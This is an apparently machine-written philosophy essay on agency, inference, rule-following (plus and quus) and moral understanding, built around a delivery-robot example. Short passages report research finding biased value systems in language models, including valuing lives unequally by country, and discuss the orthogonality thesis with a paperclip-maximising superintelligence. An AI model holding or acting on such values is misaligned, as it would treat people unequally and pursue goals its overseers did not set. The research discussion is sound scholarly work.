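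One objection is that content also depends on what a system is connected to. If one of two identical thermostats controls a heater and the other an air conditioner, we would say that only the first is trying to warm the room. Ku can answer that each refers only to its own sensor, not to the room. It is harder to say who has to find the explanation better, since a being that could calculate the path of every atom would not need to mention beliefs. Ku replies that a physical state is a belief if it plays the right role, whether or not anyone needs to mention it.

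The last step concerns higher-order preferences, or preferences about what to value or how to decide. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be ruled by cravings. Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one they would reach if they made better decisions by their own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions. To find it, we simulate every way the person might develop, then combine the resulting utilities. We give more weight to versions that meet the person's standards, remain recognisably the same agent, and are more likely to occur. We then translate each person's concepts into the things those concepts refer to, and combine the results for different people.

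The robot has preferences about arrival times but none about its preferences, so this last step has nothing to work on.

One reader asked how Ku would tell a distortion from a value, since people may disagree about whether something is a bias or a taste, and much of what makes people unique might count as distortion. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in what someone values that their own higher-order standards don't account for. This definition is clear, but it depends on having identified those standards correctly in the first step. It also helps little with someone whose higher-order standard is never to reconsider anything. Ku would discount such a standard if it came from pressure to fit in, but not if it was sincere.

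Another reader noticed that people's utilities in the original version only ranked outcomes and so couldn't determine whether a middling outcome was better than an even chance of the best or the worst. The robot faces a similar choice between the ring road and the bridge. Ku agreed to rank gambles as well as outcomes.

### Do language models steer?

Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most trained policies aren't agents, because they don't change after training and so can't adapt when their actions start to have different effects. A language model's weights don't usually change during a conversation either. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because we can tell them that something has changed, and we can also tell a language model.

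Suppose a language model handles the pharmacy's orders and receives a message that the "confirm" button now cancels them. If the model stops pressing the button, it has adapted as a human clerk would. A stricter test would change the button without any message and check whether the model stops pressing it after seeing the cancelled orders. A model that can use software and read what comes back might pass, but a chatbot that only answers one question can't, because it never sees the results of its actions.

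Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, would look instead at how the system processes information. They distinguish three classes:

- In Class I, the output depends only on the current input, perhaps scaled up or down.
- In Class II, the system also has a memory, but it combines memory and input by a fixed rule.
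- In Class III, the rule itself changes as a result of the system's own activity.

They write the third class as

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

where the rule T turns the input I into the output R, with some noise ε, and G changes the rule after each output. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough. They put an ordinary on/off thermostat in Class I, but a "bang-bang" thermostat, which also just switches between on and off, in Class II.

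Classes II and III are also hard to tell apart. G never changes, so if we treat T as part of the system's memory, a Class III system has a memory and a fixed rule, just like a Class II system. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, in Class III, but if such a network's weights are fixed, its rule is fixed too. Language models are hard to classify for the same reason. Each word a model writes affects how it responds to the next input, and we can describe this as a changing rule or as a fixed rule with a growing memory. As with the reports about the bridge, the classification depends on what we call a rule and what we call an input.

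Experiments can avoid this question by testing whether a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues gave language models tasks such as building towers from simulated blocks. They tested the skills each task required separately, estimated how well each model would do if it used those skills fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance. Most models fell short of the estimate, and encouraging them in the prompt made only a moderate difference. The method is a good way to distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability, though the results apply to models from early 2025.

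The experimenters also chose the goal. The model that handles the pharmacy's orders could work for a rival if someone changed its instructions. It still steers outcomes, as the courier does, but this raises the question of whether the model has preferences of its own.

In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for such preferences by asking language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and fitting utilities to the answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, with fewer circular preferences, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems were emerging in them. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, a model's answers implied that lives in one country were worth more than lives in another.

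Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell disputed this kind of evidence in the same year. They found that models' answers to questions about values changed considerably with the question's format, and that small differences in method could change the conclusion. Forced choices also make a model pick between two lives even if it would otherwise call them equally valuable. If the wording tips it slightly towards one answer, the fitted utilities will record a preference that it wouldn't otherwise express.

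Even stable answers wouldn't show that a model uses the fitted utilities to choose its actions. It might have learned from its training text which outcomes people usually prefer, and report those preferences without acting on them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple probe could read the utilities from a model's neurons, but a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network never uses. The evidence would be stronger if researchers changed the internal value for "the medicine arrives early" and the model then answered differently and sent the robot by a different road.

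## What is it to follow an argument rather than be changed by it?

Researchers who change a value inside a language model can change what it does without giving it any reason to act differently. A sentence can do the same. Suppose four delivery robots are heading for the bridge when the dispatcher sends this message over the radio:

1. If the river is above three metres, the bridge is closed.
2. The river is above three metres.
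3. So the bridge is closed.

All four robots turn round and take the ring road. The first avoids any place that a message mentions together with the word "closed". The second accepts whatever the dispatcher concludes. The third turns round at any loud noise, and the radio was loud. The fourth turns round because the first two lines support the third, so only the fourth has followed the argument.

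The fourth robot might still believe the river reading only because it came from a reliable dispatcher, but whether the reading supports the conclusion doesn't depend on the dispatcher. The second robot is a harder case than it looks. Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, imagines someone who accepts some premises, is told that they support a conclusion, and accepts the conclusion for that reason. He leaves open whether this person has inferred anything, since they haven't carried out the inference themselves.

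It also isn't enough for belief in the premises to cause belief in the conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example in which a man believes he sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and so comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief led to the second, but he didn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. Inference can be missing even when one thought leads directly to another, with no event like the spilled coffee in between. Boghossian describes a depressive who can't think that he is having fun without immediately thinking how much suffering there is in the world, though he doesn't infer the second thought from the first.

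### Achilles and the Tortoise

Perhaps the missing ingredient is a further belief, that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows what goes wrong if we treat this belief as another premise. The two characters discuss a short argument from Euclid:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
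- Z: So these sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles replies that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too, once Achilles has written it in his notebook as C.

The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. Achilles tells him that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts that too, and Achilles writes it in the notebook as D. Achilles then threatens that Logic will "take you by the throat", so the Tortoise asks him to write down what Logic would say, which becomes E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached about a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

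Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody published a reply to the dialogue in Carroll's lifetime. Philosophers now regard it as a classic.

However many lines the Tortoise adds to the notebook, someone still has to draw the conclusion. A rule of inference therefore has to do a different job from a premise. The same is true in a computer. We can store "if A and B are true, add Z" in the robot's memory, but nothing happens until a processor acts on it, and the processor doesn't need another stored sentence to do so. This stops the regress for a machine, but it doesn't settle whether the machine has followed an argument or has only gone from one state to the next, as the depressive did.

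### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's answer is the taking condition. To infer a conclusion, a thinker must take the premises to support it and must draw it for that reason. Suppose a depressive person thinks that he is having fun, and this makes him think of the suffering in the world. He isn't inferring, because he doesn't take the first thought to support the second.

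Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that inferring is something we do, with the aim of finding out what our beliefs support. He also thinks the condition explains why nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but without a proof an ordinary person can't see the axioms as supporting it.

"Taking" is hard to explain. If it is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, we have to explain how this belief leads the thinker to the conclusion. If the thinker has to reason from it, the Tortoise's regress starts again. The belief may also be too sophisticated for some thinkers. In another of Boghossian's examples, a boy playing hide-and-seek sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be hiding somewhere else, because the friend wouldn't have left it by his own hiding place.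 This looks like reasoning, but the boy may have no concept of one proposition following from another.

Wright shows that the regress returns whether the content of the taking state is general or specific.

- If it is general, such as "all arguments of this form are good", the robot must work out that the message about the bridge has this form, which takes another inference.
- If it is specific, such as "these two lines support that one", we have to explain how the robot got into this state. It can handle endless arguments that it has never met before, so it presumably derives each specific state from something general, which again takes an inference.

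Treating taking as a mere disposition avoids the regress, but a disposition isn't enough for following an argument. On this view, the robot just tends to believe the third line when it believes the first two. A stone tends to fall when we let go of it, but it isn't following the law of gravity in the way that someone follows an argument. The depressive also has a reliable disposition without following an argument.

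### Seeming right

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, thinks that dispositions are enough to explain rule-following if we choose the right ones. On his account, we follow a rule when we act on a disposition both to do something and to have it seem right to us. Seeming right involves recognising that we could check what we did and might then change our minds; it isn't a feeling. If you pick 125 as a random number, there is nothing to check. If you give 125 as the answer to 68 + 57, you can do the sum again, and a different result would make you doubt the first one. Neither the stone nor the depressive has anything like this openness to correction.

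A person can follow a rule without believing that they ought to. Broome's example is someone who avoids the lines on the pavement. Stepping on a line seems wrong to them, although they may think the game is silly. Broome concludes that a reasoner doesn't need the concept of a reason.

But if whatever seems right to someone is right by their own rule, they can never break it. Broome replies in *Responses* (2016) with the example of a learner who adds a long column of numbers. The right answer by the learner's own rule is the one they would get most often if they repeated the sum several times, so a single slip counts as a mistake. A learner who always answers 1004 to 1000 + 2 is wrong by the rules of arithmetic but not by their own rule.

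Broome suggests that we can treat this disposition as an implicit form of taking. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, reply that the disposition shows at most that the reasoner doesn't take the premises to be irrelevant. Machines can also have much of what Broome describes. We could program the robot to do every sum three times and discard any result that didn't come up again. Broome says that the attitude of seeming right either consists in a complex disposition or shows itself in one. If the attitude consists in such a disposition, the robot would have part of it.

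### Primitive inference, or no taking at all

Boghossian came to think that inference might be primitive, meaning we can't explain it in terms of anything else. This may be true, but it doesn't help us decide whether a machine infers.

He was more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), where he argues that basic taking states come from intuition, such as the vivid impression that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. These states then guide thought without further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to play a backhand whenever the ball comes to her left doesn't have to reason from this intention during a rally. In quick, everyday reasoning, the taking state is tacit, like our knowledge of how to unlock a familiar phone.

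The tennis player example is a good answer to the regress, but Wright had already noticed that answers of this kind make the taking condition seem unnecessary. If a mental state can lead us to the right action without our taking it to support that action, believing the premises might lead us to the conclusion in the same way.

Wright therefore drops the condition. On his "Simple Proposal", a thinker infers a conclusion when they accept some premises, go on to accept the conclusion, and do so for the reason that they accept the premises. He compares this to a woman who wants a beer, believes there is some in the fridge, and goes to the kitchen. Her desire and belief explain the trip. She doesn't need to think they are good reasons for going, and a smart dog can act for reasons without the concept of a reason.

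A person who acts on her beliefs and desires isn't following a rule that tells her to do what will satisfy her desires. If she regularly failed to act on her supposed beliefs and desires, we would doubt that she had them. Wright thinks the basic rules of inference are like this. Someone who said that the bridge is closed if the river is high, and that the river is high, but never drew any conclusion from such statements, probably wouldn't understand the word "if".

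Wright admits that he has no account of what it is to do something for a particular reason. He also admits that his comparison doesn't explain bad inferences that people make repeatedly, since we don't have to reason badly to have beliefs.

McHugh and Way also reject the condition, as does Smithies in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*. McHugh and Way distinguish taking premises to support a conclusion from treating them as if they did. Similarly, someone who sits on a chair treats it as strong enough to hold them, usually without thinking about its strength. This distinction fits the case of the boy playing hide-and-seek, and it allows that a machine might infer without having any thoughts about whether its premises support its conclusion.

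Boghossian would exclude machines for a different reason: we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning. He also excludes the piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. But he makes clear that he is choosing the notion of inference that matters for judging how well people manage their beliefs. The plover can fall outside this notion and still respond to what it has learned, unlike the robot that listens for the word "closed".

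### Plus and quus

Even if we agree that the fourth robot is following a rule, we still need to know what determines which rule it is following. Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), which he presented as a reading of Wittgenstein rather than as his own view.

Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you what 68 + 57 is, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, quus. x quus y equals x plus y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

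| | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 1 | 57 | 57 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All your past answers fit both functions. If you reply that you learned to add by counting, the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

You might point out that you are disposed to say 125, not 5. Kripke has two objections. First, your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so the sceptic can choose a version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers. Second, people make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry, we want to say that they mean addition and get it wrong. But if their dispositions determined what they meant, they would mean some other function and always get it right.

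Kripke argues that a machine by itself doesn't determine which function it is supposed to compute. An actual machine can accept only finitely many numbers, so its behaviour fits indefinitely many functions. It can also break down when its gears slip or its wires melt. We call this a malfunction because the designer intended something else, but another designer might have wanted the wires to melt at exactly that moment.

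We met a related problem with Shagrir's gate, where we could know everything the gate would do and still be unable to choose between AND and OR. Plus and quus, however, give different answers for some numbers. If a system could handle every number and never failed, its behaviour would show which of the two it computed, but no real system can do this.

The robot's three-digit crate counter returns to zero after seven. Chalmers's strong conditionals imply that it implements an automaton with eight states. But they don't determine whether it is meant to count all the crates and has run out of digits, or is meant to start again after every eight crates. If a wire melts, the chip implements a different automaton. To say that it now implements the old one badly, we need a standard from somewhere else, such as the engineers' intentions.

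Wright thinks people's own intentions can answer Kripke because an intention can be general. In *Blind Rule-Following* (2012), Boghossian agrees that this works for a rule such as "answer every email at once", but denies that it can explain the most basic kind of rule-following. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* describes his objection as another regress, since acting on a general intention seems to require an inference from the rule to the particular case. Boghossian's later example of the tennis player suggests that this inference may not be needed.

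Broome's repeated sums don't fully answer Kripke either. They explain occasional slips, but not mistakes that someone makes every time, or what someone means for numbers they could never add. *Broome on reasoning and rule-following* likewise concludes that his account leaves the classic problem unsolved. *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions* proposes a less demanding test for dispositions. The test is whether someone draws a particular inference when they consider it and have no motive for resisting it, rather than whether they can add any two numbers.

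We don't have to solve Kripke's problem to tell the four robots apart. The sceptic could say that the fourth robot follows a rule that differs from the normal one only for arguments a billion words long. The robot would still respond to the premises in every argument it will ever meet, while the other three would not.

### Signs of following an argument

Suppose the dispatcher calls back and says, "I misread the gauge. The river is at two metres." The fourth robot should withdraw its conclusion and return to whatever it believed about the bridge before. The first three have no reason to change course unless the new message happens to contain the right word, a new conclusion or a loud noise. This test works only if the robot has no other evidence about the bridge. If it can see a barrier across the road, it should still believe that the bridge is closed.

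The robot also shouldn't conclude that the bridge must be open, because the bridge could be closed for repairs. Wright notes that children and some adults tend to make this mistake, which logicians call denying the antecedent. We can therefore test whether a system spots an invalid step by sending it a bad argument that looks very much like the good one:

1. If the river is above three metres, the bridge is closed.
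2. The river is not above three metres.
3. So the bridge is open.

A system that accepts an invalid step may still be reasoning, but badly. We learn more by pointing out the error and seeing how the system responds. Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, holds that it is either impossible or seriously irrational to infer something while judging that the premises don't support it. So if a system agrees that the step is invalid but keeps relying on it, the argument probably wasn't why it accepted the conclusion.

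A further test is to keep the form of the argument and change its content. As Wright says, someone who has the capacity for one kind of inference can make and assess endless inferences of that kind. If the fourth robot can follow the argument about the bridge, it should be able to follow one about a side door that is unlocked whenever the clinic's flag is up. A robot that relies on a memorised list of arguments will fail when we use one that isn't on the list.

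We could also ask the robot why it turned round. Wright treats a person's own answer as very good evidence of what their reasons were, but not as what makes those their reasons. For language models, we need experiments to find out whether their stated reasons drive their answers.

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A very short program could search a message for "If X, Y" and "X", and print Y. It would work for any content, reject the argument about the open bridge, and delete Y if we deleted X. But it would fail if the second line were "the water has reached three and a half metres", because the words wouldn't match. And unless something connected the program's output to the steering, the robot could print "the bridge is closed" and still drive towards it.

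## What does it take to understand a moral argument as moral?

The argument about the river ends with a fact about a bridge, while the dispatcher's argument about the clinic ends with "you ought to deliver the medicine first." A robot that handles "if" correctly could reach that conclusion too, and withdraw it when the clinic releases the robot from its promise. But the robot might still not understand what "ought" means. Similarly, a student who reads that all blickets are wugs, and that a certain object is a blicket, can correctly conclude that the object is a wug without knowing what a wug is.

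Philosophers have suggested that, besides using logic, the robot would need to grasp moral concepts such as *ought* and *wrong* and to understand why particular acts are right or wrong.

### Predicting what people call wrong

Suppose the engineers replace the crude message handler with a program trained on thousands of the townspeople's moral judgements. Given a description of an act, this predictor outputs "wrong" almost exactly when the townspeople would. It labels breaking the promise to the clinic "wrong" if the robot does it just to save time, but not if the robot does it for the man who can't breathe. The robot stores these answers next to other facts about the town, such as which cafés people call "cosy", and the answers don't affect anything it does.

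The predictor uses "wrong" as we do, but two thought experiments suggest that sharing a moral concept is something other than matching usage.

In 1952, R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals. By coincidence, the islanders' word for praising people is "good". They apply it to bold warriors with large collections of scalps, while the missionary applies it to gentle people. If "good" just stood for the features each side looks for, both sides would be right and would have nothing to argue about. Hare thought they would understand each other's use of the word perfectly well, because both use it to commend people, and would disagree about whom to admire.

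### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a similar case in the early 1990s, as an objection to the theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates our use of it. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) illustrates the theory with a simple example: if we praise acts because they maximise happiness, "right" refers to maximising happiness.

The same kind of theory works well for "water". Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain a different liquid, XYZ. Visitors from Earth would conclude that the word "water" means something else there, not that the locals are wrong about water.

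Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "right" and "wrong" to judge acts and institutions, much as we do. Conformity to strict rules regulates their usage, while happiness regulates ours. If breaking the promise to the clinic would make everyone slightly happier, we would call it right and they would call it wrong. If the theory were correct, we would just mean different things by "right", as with "water". Horgan and Timmons think it is much more natural to say that we disagree about what is right.

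According to *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defenders of the theory usually explain these intuitions away or adjust their account of moral language to fit them. Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, argues that the intuitions aren't evidence about meaning. Knowing English makes us good judges of how to use English sentences, but nobody on Earth speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth, so we have no special ability to tell whether its words translate into ours. Horgan and Timmons, in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, defend the intuitions against another attempt to debunk them.

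Even if the intuitions are reliable, they show only that people whose usage differs can share a moral concept. To conclude that the predictor lacks the concept, we need to know what the people on the two planets share. The obvious candidate is that both use "right" in deciding what to do, which the predictor never does.

### Settling what to do

Allan Gibbard made this role central in *Thinking How to Live* (2003). On his view, to conclude that you ought to deliver the medicine first is to decide to do so. We can also plan for situations we will never face. If you think Caesar ought not to have crossed the Rubicon, your plan for being in Caesar's position is not to cross it. This explains how people on distant planets could disagree, because their plans for the same situation can conflict even if different things led them to those plans.

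Ralph Wedgwood agrees that the role of "ought" in planning fixes its meaning, but he treats moral judgements as beliefs that can be true or false in the ordinary way. On his account, someone who believes they ought to do something is committed to making it part of their ideal plan. "Ought" then refers to whatever makes such a plan correct.

The predictor fails on both accounts because the planner never uses its answers. The engineers could easily connect the two by subtracting 10 from the utility of any act that the predictor labels "wrong".

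Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, describes this kind of connection in *Created Already In Motion*. He imagines a mind that believes it is "fuzzle" to pull a toddler off the train tracks. The belief doesn't lead to action unless the mind also has a process that sends acts labelled "fuzzle" to its action system. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things doesn't help, for the same reason that the Tortoise's notebook never produced a conclusion.

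One reader objected that "fuzzle", as Yudkowsky describes it, just means "what I have decided to do". The robot also sends its choice of the ring road to its motors, and that choice isn't a moral one. Gibbard suggested in 1990 that an act is morally wrong if it would make sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for other people to be angry. This distinguishes a broken promise from a poor choice of road. The robot with the penalty doesn't make this distinction. It will break a promise, just as it will take a toll road, if the saving is large enough, and it has no reason to apologise afterwards.

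### Judging without caring

Motivational internalists think that nobody could sincerely judge that they ought to keep a promise without feeling some motivation to keep it. This seems to follow if the role of "ought" is to settle what to do. Externalists think that a moral judgement motivates us only with the help of something else, such as a desire to be a good person. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, who study the nature of moral judgement. About 41% of them accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% externalism.

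Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, who makes the same moral judgements as other people but doesn't care about those judgements. She might write excellent papers on ethics and give her friends good advice. If such a person is possible, strong internalism is false.

Internalists usually reply that the amoralist isn't making moral judgements. When she says that lying is wrong, they argue, she means only that other people call it "wrong". Hare called this the "inverted commas" use of the word. This account may be unfair to the ethics professor, but it fits the predictor exactly, since the engineers built it to report what other people call wrong.

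In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares the amoralist to a woman, blind from birth, who has a machine that lets her feel the colours of objects through her skin. She always uses "red" correctly. Some people would say that she has the concept of red, and others that she lacks it because she has never seen anything red. Her correct usage can't settle this dispute, so the amoralist's correct use of moral words can't settle whether the amoralist has moral concepts either.

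Many internalists hold only that a moral judgement motivates people who are rational or psychologically normal. This allows for a depressed man who knows that he ought to visit his mother but can't get out of bed. The view is harder to apply to the robot, whose choices satisfy expected utility theory perfectly. The robot is therefore rational in the decision theorist's sense, whether or not the word "wrong" affects it. An internalist who calls the robot irrational for ignoring its moral judgements needs a richer idea of rationality.

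Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that externalism gives engineers a much easier task. Under externalism they need only build a machine that makes moral judgements, while under internalism those judgements must also motivate the machine, and it is unclear what motivation would be for an AI. The paper probably exaggerates this difficulty for a robot that already plans. Subtracting 10 from the utility of acts labelled "wrong" makes the robot's choices depend on the label, which is a thin sort of motivation. It is harder to make the label count as a moral judgement.

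### What the fund manager misses

In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) describes an amoralist, a hedge fund manager who is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people need and raising its price enormously. He knows that this would be wrong, and he can explain why: no one could justify it to the patients who would go without. But he thinks "so what?", concludes that he should do whatever makes the most money, and raises the price.

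Dishaw thinks the manager's understanding of morality is defective, not just his motives. A second manager might correctly conclude that he shouldn't raise the price, but give in to greed. The first manager never reaches that conclusion, because he doesn't understand how the wrongness of an act bears on what he should do.

Perhaps the first manager doesn't really know what "wrong" means, and so can't understand why anything is wrong. Dishaw replies that we can understand why something is so without knowing everything about it. Suppose Zoe became an ophthalmologist because the job pays well and helps people. Alice can understand why Zoe did so without knowing that ophthalmologists are doctors. Similarly, the manager can know what makes the price rise wrong without realizing that its wrongness counts against doing it.

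An externalist could answer that the manager misses nothing. He has considered and rejected the claim that morality gives him reasons. He may be terribly mistaken, but people can understand claims they reject. The example does show that explaining a moral verdict and using it in deciding are separate abilities. The robot with the unconnected predictor has neither, since it can't say why anything is wrong. If the engineers added fluent explanations but left the planner unchanged, the robot would be like the first manager. If its planner chose the clinic but an old routine then sent it to the supermarket, it would be more like the second.

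### Knowing why and understanding why

In 2009, Alison Hills listed the abilities that she thinks someone needs in order to understand why an act is right or wrong. We can apply them to the promise:

| Ability | What the robot would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | See the dispatcher's point that the clinic has planned its morning around the promise |
| Explain it in your own words | Say why the medicine comes first without repeating the dispatcher's sentence |
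| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Work out from Monday's message alone that it ought to go to the clinic first |
| Draw a similar conclusion in a similar case | See that it ought to bring a school the milk it offered on Friday |
| Find the reason, given the conclusion | When told only that it ought to go to the clinic first, cite the promise and not the size of the clinic's account |
| Find the reason in a similar case | When told that it ought to take the school its milk, find the offer that explains this |

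The predictor gets many verdicts right but can't do anything that involves explanations. A robot that memorised the dispatcher's explanation could repeat it, but would know nothing about the school.

Hills uses these abilities to separate moral understanding from moral knowledge. In one of her examples, Eleanor wonders whether it is wrong to eat meat. She asks a friend whose judgement she trusts instead of thinking it through, and believes him when he says it is. If the friend is reliable, Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong. If he adds that it is wrong because animals suffer, she may even know why. But she might have no idea what this implies about leather shoes. The abilities in the table are harder to get by listening to someone than knowledge is.

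Most of us would happily rely on a mechanic in this way about a car, so we need to explain why Eleanor's case seems different. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) considers several explanations. There might be no moral knowledge to pass on, or testimony might be unable to transmit it. Or we might have good reasons not to rely on testimony, because we should aim at understanding or because deference harms our character. Hills's ideal is someone who is "her own moral compass", a phrase of hers that Altepeter quotes in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*.

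We can accept that understanding is valuable without saying that Eleanor did anything wrong. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) agrees that testimony gives us only knowledge, but argues that there is no reason to think we would understand more by ignoring reliable advice. Jones and Schroeter (2014) also emphasise the drawbacks of denying that people can respond properly to reasons they have learned from others. These points seem right. A robot that ignored the dispatcher's explanation so that it could work everything out alone would be worse at learning about morality.

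In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, not something separate from knowledge. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow because it focuses on explanations and conclusions and leaves out what people learn from their own experience. Someone who has waited all day for a friend who promised to come may understand broken promises better than someone who can only define them.

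Suppose the robot telephones a wise ethicist before every delivery and always follows her advice. Hills would say that it has knowledge but no understanding. Sliwa can also say that it lacks understanding, because the ability to tell right from wrong belongs mostly to the ethicist. The two accounts differ more over a robot that passes every test in the table. It understands why it should keep the promise on Hills's account, but on Sliwa's its understanding might still be incomplete, since nobody has ever let it down.

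Dishaw raises another problem for Hills. We can't understand why something is so if it isn't so. Anna, a journalist, has to decide whether to tell her parents she is going to a war zone. She considers how much they would worry and how bad it would be to lie to them, and decides to lie. If that is the wrong decision, she can't understand why lying is right, because it isn't, and she doesn't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. But she still understands a good deal about her situation. Dishaw concludes that moral understanding includes grasping how each consideration counts for or against an act. By this standard, a robot that weighed the promise against the man's need for oxygen and misjudged a close case could understand more than a robot that looked up the right answer.

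### Doing right for the right reasons

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who gives everyone the correct change because cheating would be bad for business. He does the right thing but deserves no moral credit for it. The same is true of a robot that delivers to the clinic first because the clinic is the pharmacy's best customer.

Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that an act has moral worth if the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Nomy Arpaly had defended a similar view in 2003, using the example of Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes, as his town taught him, that he ought to turn Jim in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves credit because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is what makes helping him right.

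If Arpaly is right, someone can act well without making the right moral judgement. On her account, Huck acted well, though he would probably have lost a debate with the slaveholders. Following a moral argument is therefore a different achievement, and a robot could in principle keep its promise for the right reason, such as the clinic's reliance on it, while being unable to follow the dispatcher's argument at all. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* discusses some philosophers' stricter view that we can't act in a morally worthy way if we are merely deferring to someone else.

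Markovits also denies that a motive must hold in all circumstances to be good. She imagines a man who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had needed him. He still deserves credit. This matters because we have been testing the robot's reasons by changing the situation. Even if the robot would have ignored the promise when its battery was nearly flat, it doesn't follow that it ignored the promise today.

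Smith argues against externalism by considering what motivates good people. Suppose a woman intends to vote for one party, and a friend convinces her that she ought to vote for another. If she is good and strong-willed, she will now want to vote for the other party. An externalist has to explain this change by saying that she always wanted to do whatever was right. Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, fairness and the people they love, and that someone who helps her friends only because it is right has made a fetish of morality.

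The robot with the penalty is the fetishist that Smith complains about, because it responds to the label "wrong" and to none of the things that make an act wrong. The engineers could instead make its utility depend on whether the clinic's plans fail because of something the robot did. It would then be responding to one of the things that make promises matter.

However, a robot that cared only about the clinic's plans would not respond to an argument about the school's milk. Externalists can reply to Smith that a concern to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, is useful when we don't yet know what it is. A woman who has never thought about how farmers treat hens may read an argument about it because she wants to avoid doing wrong, and then begin to care about the hens themselves. Her motive is not fetishistic. The robot, however, has only the label to care about, so if the predictor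 makes a mistake, the robot has no other concern that could lead it to correct course.

### Reasons for any agent

Followers of Kant hope to show that nobody who acts for reasons can consistently ignore morality. Christine Korsgaard's argument, from *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), goes roughly like this:

1. A reflective agent can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act.
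2. To answer, she needs some idea of who she is, such as a parent or a doctor, that makes certain acts worth doing.
3. She needs an identity of this kind because she is a reflective being, so in treating anything as a reason she is already valuing her own humanity.
4. Reasons are public, in the way that the meanings of words are, so she must value the humanity of others too.

The robot fails at the first step. It has utilities for arrival times but never evaluates whether arriving early is a good reason for anything, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

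The philosopher G. A. Cohen challenged the second step with a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. His identity gives him reasons, including reasons to break people's legs. Korsgaard replies that he would see his mistake if he reflected long enough, but this depends on the last two steps, which many philosophers find the weakest. David Enoch objected in 2006 that someone might not care about being an agent and might be content to be a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever commits agents to morality. Korsgaard can reply that we can't argue with a being that never treats anything as a reason, but such a being could still do things like drive to the supermarket.

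### Would a superintelligence be moral?

We might expect a being much more intelligent than us to understand ethics better too, and so to behave better. Dung reports Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and other intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), Myers and Everett describe an unspoken assumption that more intelligent machines will also be more moral, and contrast it with a thesis that greater intelligence does not guarantee greater morality.

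Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. His example is a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, partly by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist in our universe.

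Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. *The Domain of Orthogonality* quotes his remark that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. A brilliant planner might not comprehend them. So the thesis doesn't imply that an agent could fully understand a moral argument and not care.

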